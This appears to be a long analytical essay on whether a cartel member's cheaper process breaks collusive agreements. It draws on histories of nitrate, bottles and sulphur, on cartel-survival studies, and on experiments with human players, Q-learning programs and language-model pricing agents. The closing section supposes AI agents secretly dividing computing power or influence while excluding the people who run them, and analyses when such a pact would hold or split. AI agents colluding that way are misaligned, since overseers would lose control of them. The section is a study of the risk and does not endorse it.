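Chile supplied nearly all the world's natural sodium nitrate, which farmers used as fertilizer and armies used for explosives. Producers used the Shanks process, which had changed little since the 1880s, to extract it from an ore called caliche. Workers blasted the ore loose, picked out the better pieces by hand and loaded them into cars. The plant boiled the ore in small tanks to dissolve the nitrate, then ran off the liquid and dried it.

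The Guggenheims, an American mining family, started up a different process in 1926 at a plant called María Elena. The chemistry was much the same, since the nitrate still dissolved in water and crystallized when the solution cooled. The savings came from the enormous scale. Draglines stripped off the soil, and electric shovels loaded everything underneath without sorting. Crushers reduced it to pieces smaller than three quarters of an inch, which were soaked in concrete tanks that held 7,500 tons each. Time's *Nitrate Trust*, a news report from the period, reported that the process cut labour costs by 75% and fuel by 72%, and could use ore with as little as 8% nitrate, less than half the minimum for the Shanks process.

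*La Industria del Salitre de Chile* (1930), published in a Santiago engineers' journal, shows where these savings came from. At María Elena, some 700 men dug about 16,000 tons of caliche a day, which would have taken 6,000 men working by hand. Waste heat from the plant's diesel engines and refrigeration machinery warmed the water in the tanks. Digging and loading cost about a third as much per ton of caliche as under the old process, but about half as much per unit of nitrate, because the ore was poorer. At its usual ore grade and recovery rate, the plant needed roughly 14 tons of ore for each ton of nitrate.

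These figures cover only the cost of labour and fuel, or of digging and loading. The new process was profitable only in very large plants, which the Guggenheims had to finance before they sold anything. Total cost must therefore have fallen by less than three quarters, but it is hard to say by how much.

The Chilean producers had an association, but it is unclear whether its quotas bound the Guggenheims when they began production. *Disruptive Technologies, Financial Crisis and Political Shocks*, a business-history paper on the Guggenheims in Chile, says that they ran their plant alongside the older producers for a time. In 1929 they bought Lautaro, their most important local competitor. They then spent a year negotiating with the Chilean government over a joint company, COSACH, which the government approved by law in July 1930. COSACH absorbed most of the remaining producers, and *Time* reported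 that it would gradually close the Shanks plants.

The engineers' journal gives what it calls *cuotas*, or quotas, for 1930: 2.25 million tons a year for the Shanks plants and 1.25 million for the Guggenheim plants. These numbers are closer to capacity than to an agreed limit, because the second includes a plant the Guggenheims did not finish until July 1931. According to the article, as new Guggenheim plants were built, they would take over the old Shanks quotas. The best deal in the earlier Cournot example also moved production to the cheaper process. A merger makes this easier because nobody has to trust a rival to keep paying.

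### How much to blame synthetic nitrogen

Competition from synthetic fertilizer is a strong rival explanation for the merger. European chemical companies had learned to make nitrogen fertilizer from the air and were expanding fast. The older Chilean producers would have faced this competition even if the Guggenheims had never come to Chile. Many of the British firms had been closing plants or moving into other trades, and most of those that remained sold out between 1929 and 1931. The Guggenheims and the government both hoped that a single exporter could bargain better with the Europeans, according to *Disruptive Technologies, Financial Crisis and Political Shocks*.

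The bargaining led almost at once to a one-year pact, which the Chileans and the Europeans signed in August 1930. It covered 98% of European nitrate production and, with Chile, about 80% of the world's capacity. It limited exports, regulated prices and set up a fund to compensate members for the output they gave up. The signatories also agreed that existing capacity would meet demand for many years, so nobody should build new plants. The engineers' article supported the pact. It argued that a price war would probably last only until the less efficient plants closed, after which prices would rise again. It added that any agreement was unlikely to last very long, since each country wanted its own supply of nitrogen in case of war.

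The Chilean producers therefore had to combine because of synthetic nitrogen, and the Guggenheims ended up in charge because of the new process. The industry had two innovators, one in Chile and one abroad, and the one abroad probably did more damage. COSACH could not raise new capital during the Depression, and a new Chilean government announced the company's liquidation in January 1933. Nobody seems to have worked out how much of the lost demand was due to the Depression and how much to synthetic nitrogen.

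After COSACH, a state-controlled corporation took over sales and again gave each producer a percentage quota. In 1942 the Guggenheims' two companies together had 58%, and a company formed from the other producers had 31%. A few small firms that had never joined COSACH shared the rest. Producers chose half the corporation's directors, in proportion to their quotas, and the other half represented the state. The firms with the cheaper process therefore ended up with the larger quota, but only after the COSACH merger, its collapse and a new law.

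### The Owens bottle machine

In European bottle making, unlike the earlier cases, the cheaper process came from an outside inventor. Michael Owens, an American glassworker, developed the first fully automatic bottle machine in the early 1900s. It sucked molten glass into a mould and blew the bottle without a skilled glassblower. By the usual account, bottle makers from several European countries formed an association in 1907 to buy the European rights, reportedly for about 12 million marks. The association then limited the number of machines its members could use.

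If that account is right, this is the best example of a cartel adopting a breakthrough without breaking up. No member got the machine alone, so none gained a cost advantage that would have made a price war attractive. The rationing would also have protected members whose money was tied up in hand-blowing works, but buyers would have waited longer for cheap bottles.

The earlier fixed-demand example shows why an inventor might prefer to sell to the whole group. Two members each have a cost of 6, and the inventor's process lowers it to 4. If they bid against each other and a price war follows, the winner will earn 200 per period and the loser nothing. Each would therefore bid up to 200, leaving neither any profit. If they buy the process together and keep colluding, they will earn 600 between them. Any joint price between 200 and 600 would then leave the inventor and both members better off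 than the auction would.

The example assumes that everyone can use the process equally well. In practice, a firm with large orders for standard bottles would have gained far more from the machine than a small works making many different shapes, so the members still had reason to disagree. The evidence for how they settled this, which matters most here, is second-hand. Without the association's contracts or minutes, it is unclear whether the rations followed the members' old shares or gave more to the firms best placed to use the machines, and how often members wanted more machines than they were allowed.

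### Sicilian sulphur and an American outsider

Sicily supplied most of the world's sulphur in the nineteenth century. Miners dug the ore by hand, often with boys carrying it to the surface, and burned part of the sulphur to melt out the rest. From 1896 the British-backed Anglo-Sicilian Sulphur Company bought the output of most of the mines and held up the price, much as the bromine distributors did.

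Herman Frasch, a German-born chemist working in the United States, found a way to reach a sulphur deposit in Louisiana that lay under quicksand. He drilled a well and pumped down water heated under pressure to far above its normal boiling point. This melted the sulphur underground, and compressed air helped lift it to the surface, where it hardened, nearly pure. His first successful trial was in 1894, but his company, Union Sulphur, took about ten more years to reach large-scale production. It then took over the American market, which had been one of Sicily's best.

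Frasch was outside the Sicilian cartel and had never accepted a quota from it. The Anglo-Sicilian company's arrangement ended in 1906, when American sulphur was already replacing Sicilian. The Italian government immediately set up a new consortium and made membership compulsory for the Sicilian mines. Within a few years, the consortium had agreed with Union Sulphur to divide markets. The outside threat seems to have tightened the Sicilians' organization rather than destroyed it.

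Compulsory membership stopped Sicilian mine owners from leaving and undercutting the rest, but it could not change Frasch's costs, and the Sicilians still had to give up sales to him. They had never controlled Frasch's output, whereas the distributors had controlled Dow's until he left the bromine pool.

The comparison is loose. Sicily's government could force producers to cooperate, which American pools could never do. It is also hard to tell from the broad outline of events what the mine owners wanted in 1906, and some may have welcomed the end of the old arrangement for reasons unrelated to Louisiana.

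The table compares the four cases with Dow's.

| Industry | Innovator | Was it a member? | What happened to the quotas | Evidence that the innovation broke the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bromine, 1902 | Dow Chemical | In practice, yes | Distributors were willing to raise Dow's quota, but it left | Strong, though Dow also wanted its own customers |
| Steel rails, 1897 | Carnegie | Yes | Pool dissolved; leading firms possibly shared orders again by late 1898; merger in 1901 | Good for the cost lead, weak for the break, since another member withdrew |
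| Chilean nitrate, 1926–33 | The Guggenheims | Unclear | Merger replaced the old producers; quotas later returned, with 58% for the Guggenheims' companies | Weak, because synthetic nitrogen explains the merger at least as well |
| European bottles, 1907 | Owens | No | Members reportedly bought the rights together and rationed the machines | None; the agreement apparently absorbed the innovation, but the account is second-hand |
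| Sicilian sulphur, about 1903–08 | Frasch | No | Government made the cartel compulsory, and it later divided markets with Frasch's company | Weak; the outsider took sales, but a tighter cartel followed |

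## What studies of many cartels show about innovation and breakdown

The industry histories show that a member's cheaper process can help to end a cartel, but they can't show how often this happens. That would take a large collection of cartels, including those that survived a member's innovation. Economists have built several large collections to study how long cartels last and why they end, but most contain little or nothing about innovation.

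### What ended the cartels

Levenstein and Suslow compare nine samples of cartels. Some cover international cartels going back to 1819, others cover legal export cartels, and others consist of cases that American prosecutors brought from 1890 onwards. The average cartel lifespan ranges from 3.7 years, in Suslow's interwar data, to 10 years for Japanese export cartels, which had their government's active support. The survey also includes case studies of 50 cartels in 19 industries. Their median lifespan was six years, but a few lasted for decades, which raised the average to 14.

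For some of these samples, researchers also recorded why the cartels ended. The table gives Levenstein and Suslow's figures for the samples of Paul Eckbo, James Griffin and Suslow, and for the case studies.

| Cause of breakdown | Eckbo, 23 cartels | Eckbo, 29 cartels | Griffin, 54 cartels | Suslow, 71 cartels | Case studies, 50 cartels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating or disagreement | 43% | 59% | 33% | 24% | Bargaining about a quarter, cheating 6% |
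| Entry or substitute products | 26% | 41% | 33% | 15% | Just over a third |
| War, legal action and other outside events | 30% | – | 50% | 61% | About a quarter |
| Technological change | – | – | 9% | – | No share given |

Only Griffin counts technological change as a separate cause of breakdown. He often lists more than one cause for a cartel, so his column adds up to more than 100%. Levenstein and Suslow name four cartels that technological change ended (rubber, zinc, sulphur and nitrate), although the 9% in their table corresponds to five cartels.

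The 9% figure could overstate how often a member's innovation ends a cartel if some of the innovators were outsiders, like Frasch in sulphur and the European makers of synthetic nitrogen in the Chilean case. The figure could also be too low if Griffin recorded only a quarrel over quotas in cases where a member had cut its costs first.

The causes of breakdown can easily overlap, as they did in bromine. Levenstein and Suslow record that technological change, bargaining problems, and war or antitrust action all disrupted collusion in that industry, which had four separate cartels. Someone who had to name one cause of the 1902 break could reasonably choose either Dow's process or the dispute over who would sell his product. Their rule for newcomers also obscures the role of some innovations. If cartel members invite a new producer to join and cannot agree on its quota, Levenstein and Suslow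 count this as a bargaining problem, even if the producer wanted a large quota because of its new process.

Entry by new firms is the most common cause of breakdown in the case studies, and innovation may also account for some of it. Levenstein and Suslow cite Baker's argument that established cartel members adopt innovations more slowly than newcomers. A cartel would then attract entrants by neglecting profitable new methods as well as by keeping its price high. If Baker is right, new technology breaks more cartels than Griffin's figure suggests, but often through firms that were never members.

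The case studies give some support to the idea that renegotiation is the weak point. Secret cheating ended only three of the 50 cartels, while bargaining problems affected nearly every industry and ended about a quarter of the cartels. A member's new process can cause such problems, but so can a fall in demand or a new plant.

Two of the surveyed studies, one by Eckbo and one by Griffin, found that cartels raised prices more when their members had similar costs. Barbara Alexander's work on American pasta makers in the 1930s similarly found that the firms' costs differed too much for them to collude, even while a New Deal law relaxed the antitrust rules for them. But these studies compare industries with more and less equal costs rather than following one cartel as a member's costs fall below the others'. If costs were already unequal when the members signed, their quotas could allow for the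 difference.

Levenstein and Suslow also report an estimate that a cartel in its tenth year was 28% to 48% more likely to dissolve than one in its fifth. This pattern could arise because quotas go out of date as costs change, or because outsiders have more time to enter the market the longer a cartel keeps its price up.

### Compensation, punishment and firms that come and go

Levenstein and Suslow (2011), in *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, studied more recent international cartels that American and European authorities had prosecuted. They used a proportional hazards model, which estimates how much a given feature raises or lowers the chance that a cartel still in operation will end in the next period. They also separated cartels that the authorities ended from those that died a "natural death" through defection, disagreement or entry. A cartel that ended because a member innovated and then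 left would normally count as a natural death.

Cartels with a compensation scheme, a plan for dealing with variations in demand, were significantly less likely to break up. Cartels that retaliated against suspected cheats were significantly more likely to end on their own. An earlier study by Suslow found that cartels lasted longer when members had agreed on penalties for themselves. Together, these results suggest that the problem is actual retaliation rather than having penalties.

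Retaliation may still be a symptom of a cartel's breakdown, since members probably punish one another most when their agreement is already failing. An innovator that kept exceeding its quota would provoke retaliation and might then leave. A study without data on the innovator's costs would link the breakup to the retaliation.

An ordinary compensation scheme also probably would not keep an innovator in the cartel for long. These schemes suit changes in demand that favour one member one year and another the next, but a member with permanently lower costs would want to exceed its quota every year. Under a rule like the citric acid producers', it would have to keep buying from members whose plants cost more to run. Money would pass from the innovator to the others, as in the best deal in the Cournot example, but much of the production would stay in the more expensive plants.

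Few of the cartels in the 2011 study can help with this question, because most ended with antitrust intervention rather than collapsing on their own. *Price-Fixing Cartels and Firm Innovation* (Kang, 2025) quotes the study's estimate that the share was about 80%.

The study also found that changes in firms' own discount rates affected how long cartels lasted, but market interest rates did not. *Price-Fixing Hits Home* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2015) did find more breakups when real interest rates were high. It analysed 247 cartels from a collection of 524 that American authorities prosecuted between 1961 and 2013. Both results fit the theory that impatient members are harder to keep in a cartel. Levenstein and Suslow treat weak finances as a sign of impatience, which creates another possible confusion. A member that had borrowed heavily to build a lower-cost plant could look financially weak,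 and a researcher might attribute its departure to debt when the new plant had made leaving worthwhile.

A firm can also leave a cartel without ending it. *Membership, Stability and Internal Institutions in European Cartels* (Havell, 2015) uses European Commission decisions from 2001 to 2011 to study firms that joined a cartel already in progress or left one that continued. These were most often small firms in large cartels. Cerestar, a small citric acid producer, joined late. The other producers had set it a target of 5% of world output before it knew the cartel existed, and it formally agreed to that share in May 1992.

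Frequent joining and leaving could mean that a cartel has poor discipline, or that it is strong enough for small firms to leave whenever they would earn more outside. Havell found that cartels with more joining and leaving had a lower risk of breaking down in each period, and took this as evidence for the second explanation. A cartel that lasts longer also gives firms more time to come and go, so a fair comparison has to count each arrival and departure only from the date it happened.

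Even if the result is right, a cartel may not easily survive an innovator's departure. Havell counts a firm as leaving early only if its departure did not end the cartel, so Dow's exit from the bromine pool would appear in such data as a breakdown. The theories that Havell reviews also mostly predict that firms with high costs or little capacity will stay outside a cartel, and a member that has a much cheaper process and wants to expand is nearly the opposite.

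### Whether cartels pay for the innovations that split them

Dow reinvested its pool profits, which suggests that a cartel may finance the innovation that later breaks it up. For this to be common, cartels would have to increase innovation, and the extra innovation would have to cause some of them to break up. Kang's study tests only whether cartels increase innovation.

Kang collected all 461 known cartel cases outside finance in the United States from 1975 to 2016 and matched the 1,818 firms involved to patent records. Of these, 833 had filed at least one patent. Kang compared cartel members with firms in neighbouring markets within the same broader industry, over the four years before and after a cartel formed. The method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change among the comparison firms from the change among the members, which removes industry-wide trends such as a boom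 in semiconductor patents.

Members' patent filings rose by 28% relative to the comparison firms, or about 13 extra patents a year for the average member, which had been filing about 46. Frequently cited patents rose by 20%, and members filed in 16% more technology fields. Publicly traded members also spent 16% more on research and development, about $76 million a year each, so they were not merely patenting inventions they would once have kept secret.

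After a cartel broke up, patent filings gradually returned to their earlier level. They fell by an average of 7% in the first four years, an estimate too imprecise to distinguish from no change, and by about 10% in the longer term. During collusion, filings had risen mainly in cartels whose members held a large share of their industry's patents or sales, and in industries where patenting was common or growing fast. Kang found no clear effect in weak cartels.

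Rivals outside a cartel also benefit from its higher price. Their patenting rose by only 6%, and Kang infers that extra money explains at least a quarter of the increase among members. The rest may come from managers' greater confidence that their firms would survive and profit from new inventions. Members in industries that relied less on outside finance raised their research spending by 27.5%, which also suggests that the money mattered. But the comparison by source of finance includes only 19 colluding firms, so it is weak evidence.

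Kang does not claim that collusion caused the increase. Larger firms are more likely to form cartels, and some may have colluded when they already had good research prospects. Evidence from Britain gives less support to the idea that collusion increases innovation. Most of Britain's registered cartels ended after a 1956 law, and Levenstein and Suslow report George Symeonidis's finding that the number of innovations in research-intensive industries did not change. Studying a general ban avoids some of the problems with Kang's sample, because prosecutors did not pick the cartels one at a time. But Symeonidis counted innovations rather than patents, and openly registered cartels may have behaved differently from secret ones.

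In Engel's model, collusion weakens the incentive to innovate, but the model leaves out some of the advantages Kang has in mind, such as extra money for firms that find it hard to borrow. So it is plausible that some cartels, particularly strong ones in high-technology industries, pay for more innovation, but cartels in general probably do not.

Neither study tests whether that innovation then breaks the cartel. Kang examines how a breakup changes innovation, but not whether innovation made the breakup more likely. The patent figures also include new and better products, but the argument about quotas concerns cheaper ways to make the existing product. Patenting rose by 25% in the technology fields that cartel members shared and by 20% in other fields, a difference that is not statistically significant. Much of the new research may therefore have had little to do with the product whose price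 the firms were fixing.

An average increase also doesn't show that one member pulled ahead of the others. In the fixed-demand example, a cost cut that every member shared left the cartel as stable as before. Members of the vitamin cartel had markedly more vitamin patents once collusion began, yet the cartel lasted from 1988 to 1999 by Kang's dates.

### What data would settle the question

Most modern samples consist of cartels that were prosecuted, which could bias the results in either direction. If an innovator leaves quietly and the price falls, buyers have little reason to complain, and the authorities may never hear of the cartel. But an innovator that wants to compete has a reason to report its partners. Under the American leniency programme, which the Justice Department strengthened in 1993, the first firm to come forward can escape prosecution. It would then look as if the authorities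 had ended the cartel, even if a cheaper process had made the member willing to give it up.

The records rarely separate these possibilities. Levenstein and Suslow's sample of 524 American cartels has no information on why each one broke up or how the authorities found it. Even the dates depend on what investigators could prove and were willing to publish. Studies of older, legal cartels avoid some of these problems, but scholars tend to choose cartels that left good archives or had an eventful history.

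Sample size is also a problem. If Griffin's 9% were typical, a researcher would need about 540 cartels to find 50 that ended because of technological change, and some of those would involve outsiders. A sample of prosecuted cartels would have to be much larger. If antitrust action ended 80% of Kang's 461 cartels, about 92 would have ended in other ways, and at Griffin's rate technological change would have ended only about eight of them.

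Kang's data would still allow a simple first test. A researcher could pick out the patents for cheaper processes, identify the cartels in which one member moved well ahead of the rest, and check whether those cartels ended sooner than others. But patents are a poor measure of costs, since firms often keep a new process secret and many patented processes save very little.

A better dataset would start with legal cartels whose written agreements have been preserved, such as those in the Austrian archives or the British register. It would need each member's unit cost for each year or, failing that, the date each plant adopted a new process. It would also need the quotas, requests to change them, and payments between members. To show how often cartels survive a breakthrough, it would have to include those that gave the innovator a larger quota, shared its process or merged, as well as those that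 broke down.

Researchers could then compare cartels in which one member's costs fell with similar cartels in which everyone's costs fell together. If unequal costs break agreements, only the cartels in the first group should end sooner. The comparison would still be misleading if members invested in new processes because they were already planning to leave. The best cases would be cartels in which one member's costs fell for an unrelated reason, such as cheap hydroelectric power reaching its region years before the others'.

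## Experiments with human players and pricing algorithms

In a laboratory the experimenter sets each player's costs, so a cost difference cannot result from a player's plan to leave. Most experiments on the subject compare pairs with equal costs to pairs whose costs differ from the first round. They can show whether unequal players find it harder to collude, but the claim about innovation concerns players who agree on terms as equals and later become unequal, leaving one with a quota that is too small for it and the other with a quota it could lose.

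### Pairs with equal and unequal costs

Mason, Phillips and Nowell (1992), in *Duopoly Behavior in Asymmetric Markets*, had pairs of people choose outputs for at least 35 rounds. In 19 pairs both players had low costs, in 21 both had high costs, and in 25 one player had low costs and the other high. The mixed pairs cooperated less and took longer to settle. Comparing the high-cost pairs with the mixed pairs is the closest the study comes to showing a pair before and after one member cuts its costs, although different people played in the two groups.

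The players sat in separate rooms, did not know who their partners were, and learned each other's choices from slips of coloured paper. After round 35, each round had a one-in-five chance of being the last, which corresponds to a discount factor of 0.8.

Mason (2018), in *An Experimental Analysis of the Complications in Colluding when Firms are Asymmetric*, later re-analysed the low-cost and mixed pairs. He estimated how players responded to the previous three rounds, then used this to estimate the outputs at which they would eventually settle. The price was 4 minus one twenty-fourth of total output, and unit costs were 0 for a low-cost player and 0.5 for a high-cost one. The table shows his estimates and the profits they imply.

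| Player | Output in Cournot competition | Estimated long-run output | Profit in Cournot competition | Profit at the estimated outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each player in a low-cost pair | 32 | 29.2 | 42.7 | 45.7 |
| Low-cost player in a mixed pair | 36 | 33.2 | 54.0 | 53.0 |
| High-cost player in a mixed pair | 24 | 24.5 | 24.0 | 26.8 |

The low-cost pairs produced about 9% less than they would have in competition, and the mixed pairs about 4% less. In the mixed pairs, the low-cost player made the whole cut and ended up slightly worse off than in competition, while its partner gained 12%. Mason concludes that the high-cost player spoils cooperation. But the estimates are rough. The high-cost player's output has a standard error of 4.3 units, so that player could easily have cut output too.

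Both players in a mixed pair could have had a better deal by producing 20% less than in competition. The low-cost player would have earned 57.6 and the high-cost player 28.8. At a discount factor of 0.8, neither would have gained by cheating if cheating meant a return to competition. So collusion was possible despite the cost difference, but the players, who could not talk, failed to find terms that both would accept.

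Mason suggests that players may dislike unequal earnings, which would lead the low-cost player to hold back and the high-cost player to produce more. He also considers whether high-cost players are less patient, but being assigned that role for a single session seems unlikely to make people less patient.

### A price game in which inequality did no harm

Argenton and Müller (2012), in *Collusion in experimental bertrand duopolies with convex costs*, found no evidence that firms with equal costs colluded more than firms with unequal costs. If anything, the unequal firms reached higher prices and profits. Players chose prices rather than outputs, and costs were convex, meaning each extra unit cost more to make than the one before.

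Convex costs can remove the incentive to undercut, because a firm that undercuts its rival has to serve all the new customers at rising cost. Suppose buyers want 10 units and making *q* units costs *q*²/2. At a price of 7, a firm that sells half the total earns 22.5. If it cuts its price slightly and takes the whole market, it earns just under 20, so it has no reason to undercut even if the game is played only once. The same is true of any common price between 2.5 and 7.5. Players in such a market mainly have to settle on one of many stable prices, whereas a cartel member with constant costs can always gain immediately by cheating.

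*Collusion in Experimental Bertrand Duopolies with Convex Costs* (2009), an earlier working paper, varied what the players knew about profits. Full information raised prices and helped players settle faster when their costs were unequal, but made no difference when costs were equal. This fits the earlier argument that a member is more likely to concede a larger quota to a partner whose costs it can check.

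The two sets of results do not really contradict each other. Mason's game is closer to the case where a cheaper process lets the innovator expand at constant cost, as in the Cournot example. Argenton and Müller's result is more relevant if the innovator's plant is near its limit and extra output is expensive.

### What players agree on when they can talk

Cartel members usually negotiate, so an experiment without communication leaves out much of what matters. In *Collusion and bargaining in asymmetric Cournot duopoly*, Fischer and Normann (2019) gave one of two players lower costs and ruled out side payments. Without communication, the players essentially chose their Cournot outputs, much as Mason's mixed pairs did. When they could talk, the high-cost player gained at the low-cost player's expense.

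Fischer's doctoral thesis, *Essays on Repeated Strategic Interactions and the Organization of Multinational Firms*, contains an earlier version of the results. There, talking raised joint profits above the Cournot level, but nearly all of the increase went to the high-cost firm. An equal split of profits was the only bargaining rule that predicted the outcomes at all well.

An equal split would not keep an innovator in a cartel. In the Cournot example with costs of 20 and 40, firms that earn equal profits without side payments can make at most about 566 each, while the innovator earns 1,111 by leaving. Yet low-cost players in the experiment apparently accepted deals that earned them less than competing would have. Perhaps they cared about fairness, or found it awkward to refuse someone they had just been talking to. A company that answers to shareholders might be less generous.

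Some players won the low-cost role in a contest instead of receiving it by chance. This treatment is closer to innovation because the players earned their advantage, and low-cost players made higher profits in it. According to the thesis, however, pairs often colluded by producing equal amounts, which still favours the high-cost firm. *The Spoils of Algorithmic Collusion* uses a range of costs that includes Fischer and Normann's. For every unequal pair of costs in that range, a low-cost firm that produces no more than its rival earns less than under Cournot competition, even at the best common output. With costs of 16 and 22, it earns at most 703, compared with 729 under Cournot competition.

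### Innovation in groups of four

In *An Experiment on Innovation and Collusion*, Smyth (2019) let players innovate during the game, but they developed new products rather than cheaper processes. He had 240 students at two universities play 25 rounds in groups of four. In each round, a student could buy up to 20 attempts at innovation for 10 experimental cents each. A student who succeeded was the only seller of a new product for that round. Those who failed competed with one another to sell a standard product and could discuss prices in a chat window.

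Each attempt had a 5% chance of success in the low-innovation groups and a 15% or 25% chance in the others. Smyth designed the markets so that this chance should not affect the price of the standard product. But when all four members of a group were selling that product, its average price was about 10 cents higher in the low-innovation groups, which is about a tenth of the gap between the competitive price of $8.25 and the monopoly price of $9.26. With three sellers the difference was 9 cents and only weakly significant, and with two sellers there was no clear difference.

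Smyth attributes this result to shared experience. Players in low-innovation groups spent 90% or more of their time in the standard market, compared with 48% to 73% in the other groups. They also chatted more per round there. Across all the groups, each additional round with four sellers was associated with an average price 1.6 cents higher.

The causation could run the other way if successful collusion made players stop trying to innovate. Smyth checked this player by player and found that fewer than 5% significantly reduced their spending on innovation after a profitable round. A harder problem is that players who innovate frequently also expect to spend less time in the shared market in the future, so they have less reason to cooperate in it. This would produce the same pattern as a lack of practice at colluding, and the comparison with experience does not separate the two explanations.

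The successful innovator in this experiment stops competing with its rivals for one round and then returns as their equal. A cartel member with a permanently cheaper process, however, stays in the same market and has a lasting reason to demand more. Smyth's results therefore suggest why cartels might form less easily in innovative industries, but they provide little evidence about whether an existing quota survives a cost cut.

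### How learning algorithms come to hold prices up

Much of the research on pricing software uses Q-learning, a simple trial-and-error learning method. The program keeps a table with an entry for every action in every situation. In *The Spoils of Algorithmic Collusion*, the situation is what both firms produced in the last round, and each firm chooses among 16 outputs. The table therefore has 4,096 entries. Each entry is an estimate of the total future profit from producing that amount in that situation.

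After each round, the program replaces the entry it has just used with

0.85 × (old entry) + 0.15 × (profit this round + 0.95 × best entry in the new situation).

The 0.95 is the discount factor. Suppose the entry for a high output is 12,000. The firm chooses the high output and earns 700, a good profit for one round, but the rival's likely response leaves it in a situation where the best entry is only 11,000. The program then lowers the entry for the high output to about 11,870. If this happens repeatedly, the program stops choosing the high output, even though it contains no rule about cartels and exchanges no messages with its rival.

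At first the program picks mostly at random, and it relies more on its table over time. After 200,000 rounds, which would take a firm making one decision a day more than 500 years, it still picks at random about half the time. Such programs are useful for studying how collusion can arise without an agreement, but firms could not train them this way in a real market.

In 2020 Emilio Calvano and co-authors showed that two Q-learning programs could learn to keep prices above the competitive level and punish a rival that cut its price. After a punishment, the programs usually returned to their earlier prices. *The Spoils of Algorithmic Collusion* reports that when the firms' costs differed, the high-cost firm gained more, relative to competition, than the low-cost firm.

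*The Spoils of Algorithmic Collusion* tests cost differences more systematically, with seven pairs of costs ranging from 19 and 19 to 1 and 37. For each pair, the simulation ran 1,000 times, each time until neither of the two programs had changed its preferred actions for 100,000 rounds. Total output settled at around 40 units, well below the 48 of Cournot competition. Programs with no memory of the previous round, which therefore could not punish a rival, ended up close to competition.

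The paper concludes that the common belief that equal firms collude more easily may not hold for algorithms. This is right if collusion is measured by how far output falls short of what a monopolist would choose, but profits show a different pattern. With equal costs, the programs together earned about 1,275 per round, most of the way from the competitive profit of 1,152 to the monopoly profit of 1,296. With the most unequal costs, they earned about 1,800, the same as in competition, while a monopolist could have made 2,025. They had cut total output too far and left some of it with the high-cost firm. Buyers paid more, but the firms' combined profit did not rise, so any gain for one was a loss for the other.

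The collusion was also somewhat fragile on the low-cost side. The paper checked whether either program could have gained by departing once from what it had learned and then facing 40 rounds of its rival's response. In more than 60% of runs neither could, but in around 15% the low-cost firm's program could.

The programs divided the gains in a way that was more likely to keep an innovator in the cartel than the way people divided them. The rule that best fits the programs' behaviour is equal relative gains, which raises each firm's profit by the same percentage over what it would earn without cooperation. In the earlier Cournot example, with open competition as the baseline, this rule would give the innovator about 1,225 and its partner about 196, each about 10% more than it would earn by leaving. People who talked to each other tended towards an equal split, which would give the innovator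 much less than it could earn on its own.

### Language-model agents with unequal patience

Firms can now also let language models set prices. These models read the market's history and reason about it in words. In 2024 Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer reported that such agents could settle on prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. These agents need far less practice than Q-learning programs. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), two typical runs between unequal agents settled within 103 and 162 rounds.

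One of these runs paired agents with discount factors of 0.95 and zero. In its reasoning, the patient agent wrote about "avoiding price wars with the opponent", while the impatient one planned to undercut. The paper finds that large differences in patience can hinder collusion, as its theory predicts. In the other run, one agent had more data than its rival.

The patience test doesn't isolate the effect of inequality. An agent that puts no weight on the future has no reason to give up a profit today, whoever its partner is, so two such agents should also fail to collude. A better comparison would hold average patience constant and vary only the gap between the two agents. Patience is also an imperfect substitute for costs, because a cost lead raises what a firm earns if the agreement ends, while a change in patience does not.

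### An experiment with a cost cut midway

Mason's players and the Q-learning programs had the same costs throughout, and Fischer and Normann compared players who had earned a low-cost role with players who had not. None of these designs tests how a quota set before a cost change affects later bargaining. Two strangers with costs of 20 and 40 might easily agree on outputs of 27 and 9. A player who has been selling 15 units and earning 450 may refuse the same deal because it looks like a loss. But two players who have cooperated for a while may trust each other enough to agree on new terms.

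A direct test could use the Cournot example. Pairs with costs of 40 would negotiate quotas and play for about 20 rounds. After that, each round would have a 10% chance of being the last. The experimenter would assign the pairs that had kept an agreement at random to one of three groups:

- one player's cost falls to 20;
- both players' costs fall to 20;
- neither player's cost changes.

A further group would start with costs of 20 and 40 and play for the same length of time.

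The experiment needs a group in which both costs fall because lower costs also make the market more profitable. With both costs at 20, each firm would earn 750 under the old quotas and about 711 in competition, so the quotas would still be worth keeping. If pairs broke up much more often when only one cost fell than when both did, the inequality would be the likely reason. Comparing the pairs in which only one cost fell with the pairs that started out unequal would show whether the old quota makes agreement harder or the history of cooperation makes it easier. This comparison needs care because the three random groups include only pairs that had already managed to cooperate.

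The experiment would also have to record what players did after the cost cut, because a pair that competed for three rounds and then settled on new quotas should not count as a breakdown. Some pairs could be allowed to make side payments, and in some only the innovator would know its new cost. Varying the size of the cut would test the theory more closely, because patient players should be able to keep the old quotas as long as the innovator's cost stays above 36.25.

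Such a test could be fairly small. If 40% of pairs broke up when both costs fell and 70% when only one did, about 42 pairs in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level. For comparison, Mason, Phillips and Nowell had 25 mixed pairs.

With Q-learning programs, cutting one firm's cost partway through an experiment could easily give a misleading result. Once two programs have settled, they hardly ever try anything new. If one firm's cost then falls from 40 to 20, the firm earns more on its old quota, and the table entry for that output goes up. The entries for larger outputs don't change because the program no longer tries them. The program would therefore stick to the old quota even more firmly, although the firm would earn more in competition. The experimenter would have to make both programs explore again after the cut, and do the same with pairs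 whose costs had not changed, since renewed exploration alone might break up the collusion.

Language-model agents would be easier to test, because the experimenter could tell one of them its new cost between rounds. The experimenter could also replace one agent's model with a more capable one midway, without changing its costs or instructions, and compare those pairs with pairs in which both agents received the better model.

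## What the argument implies for AI agents whose capabilities jump

Suppose several AI agents agree to divide something they all want, such as computing power, paid tasks or influence over decisions. They exclude others from the bargain, perhaps including the people who run them. Each agent accepts a share that reflects its capabilities at the time. Then one agent quickly becomes much more capable. If cartels are a good guide, that agent may now gain more by leaving than by keeping its old share, and the others will find it harder to punish.

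A jump in one agent's capabilities would end the agreement only if each agent cares about its own share rather than the group's total, and is able to leave. The jump must also raise what that agent would get alone by more than it raises the value of its share. Finally, the agents must fail to agree on new shares, since in the Cournot example new quotas would have left both firms better off than competition. There seems to be no recorded case of AI agents making such an agreement and then splitting over a jump, so the evidence must come from cartels, theory and measurements of AI progress.

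### Who expects agreements among AI systems to last

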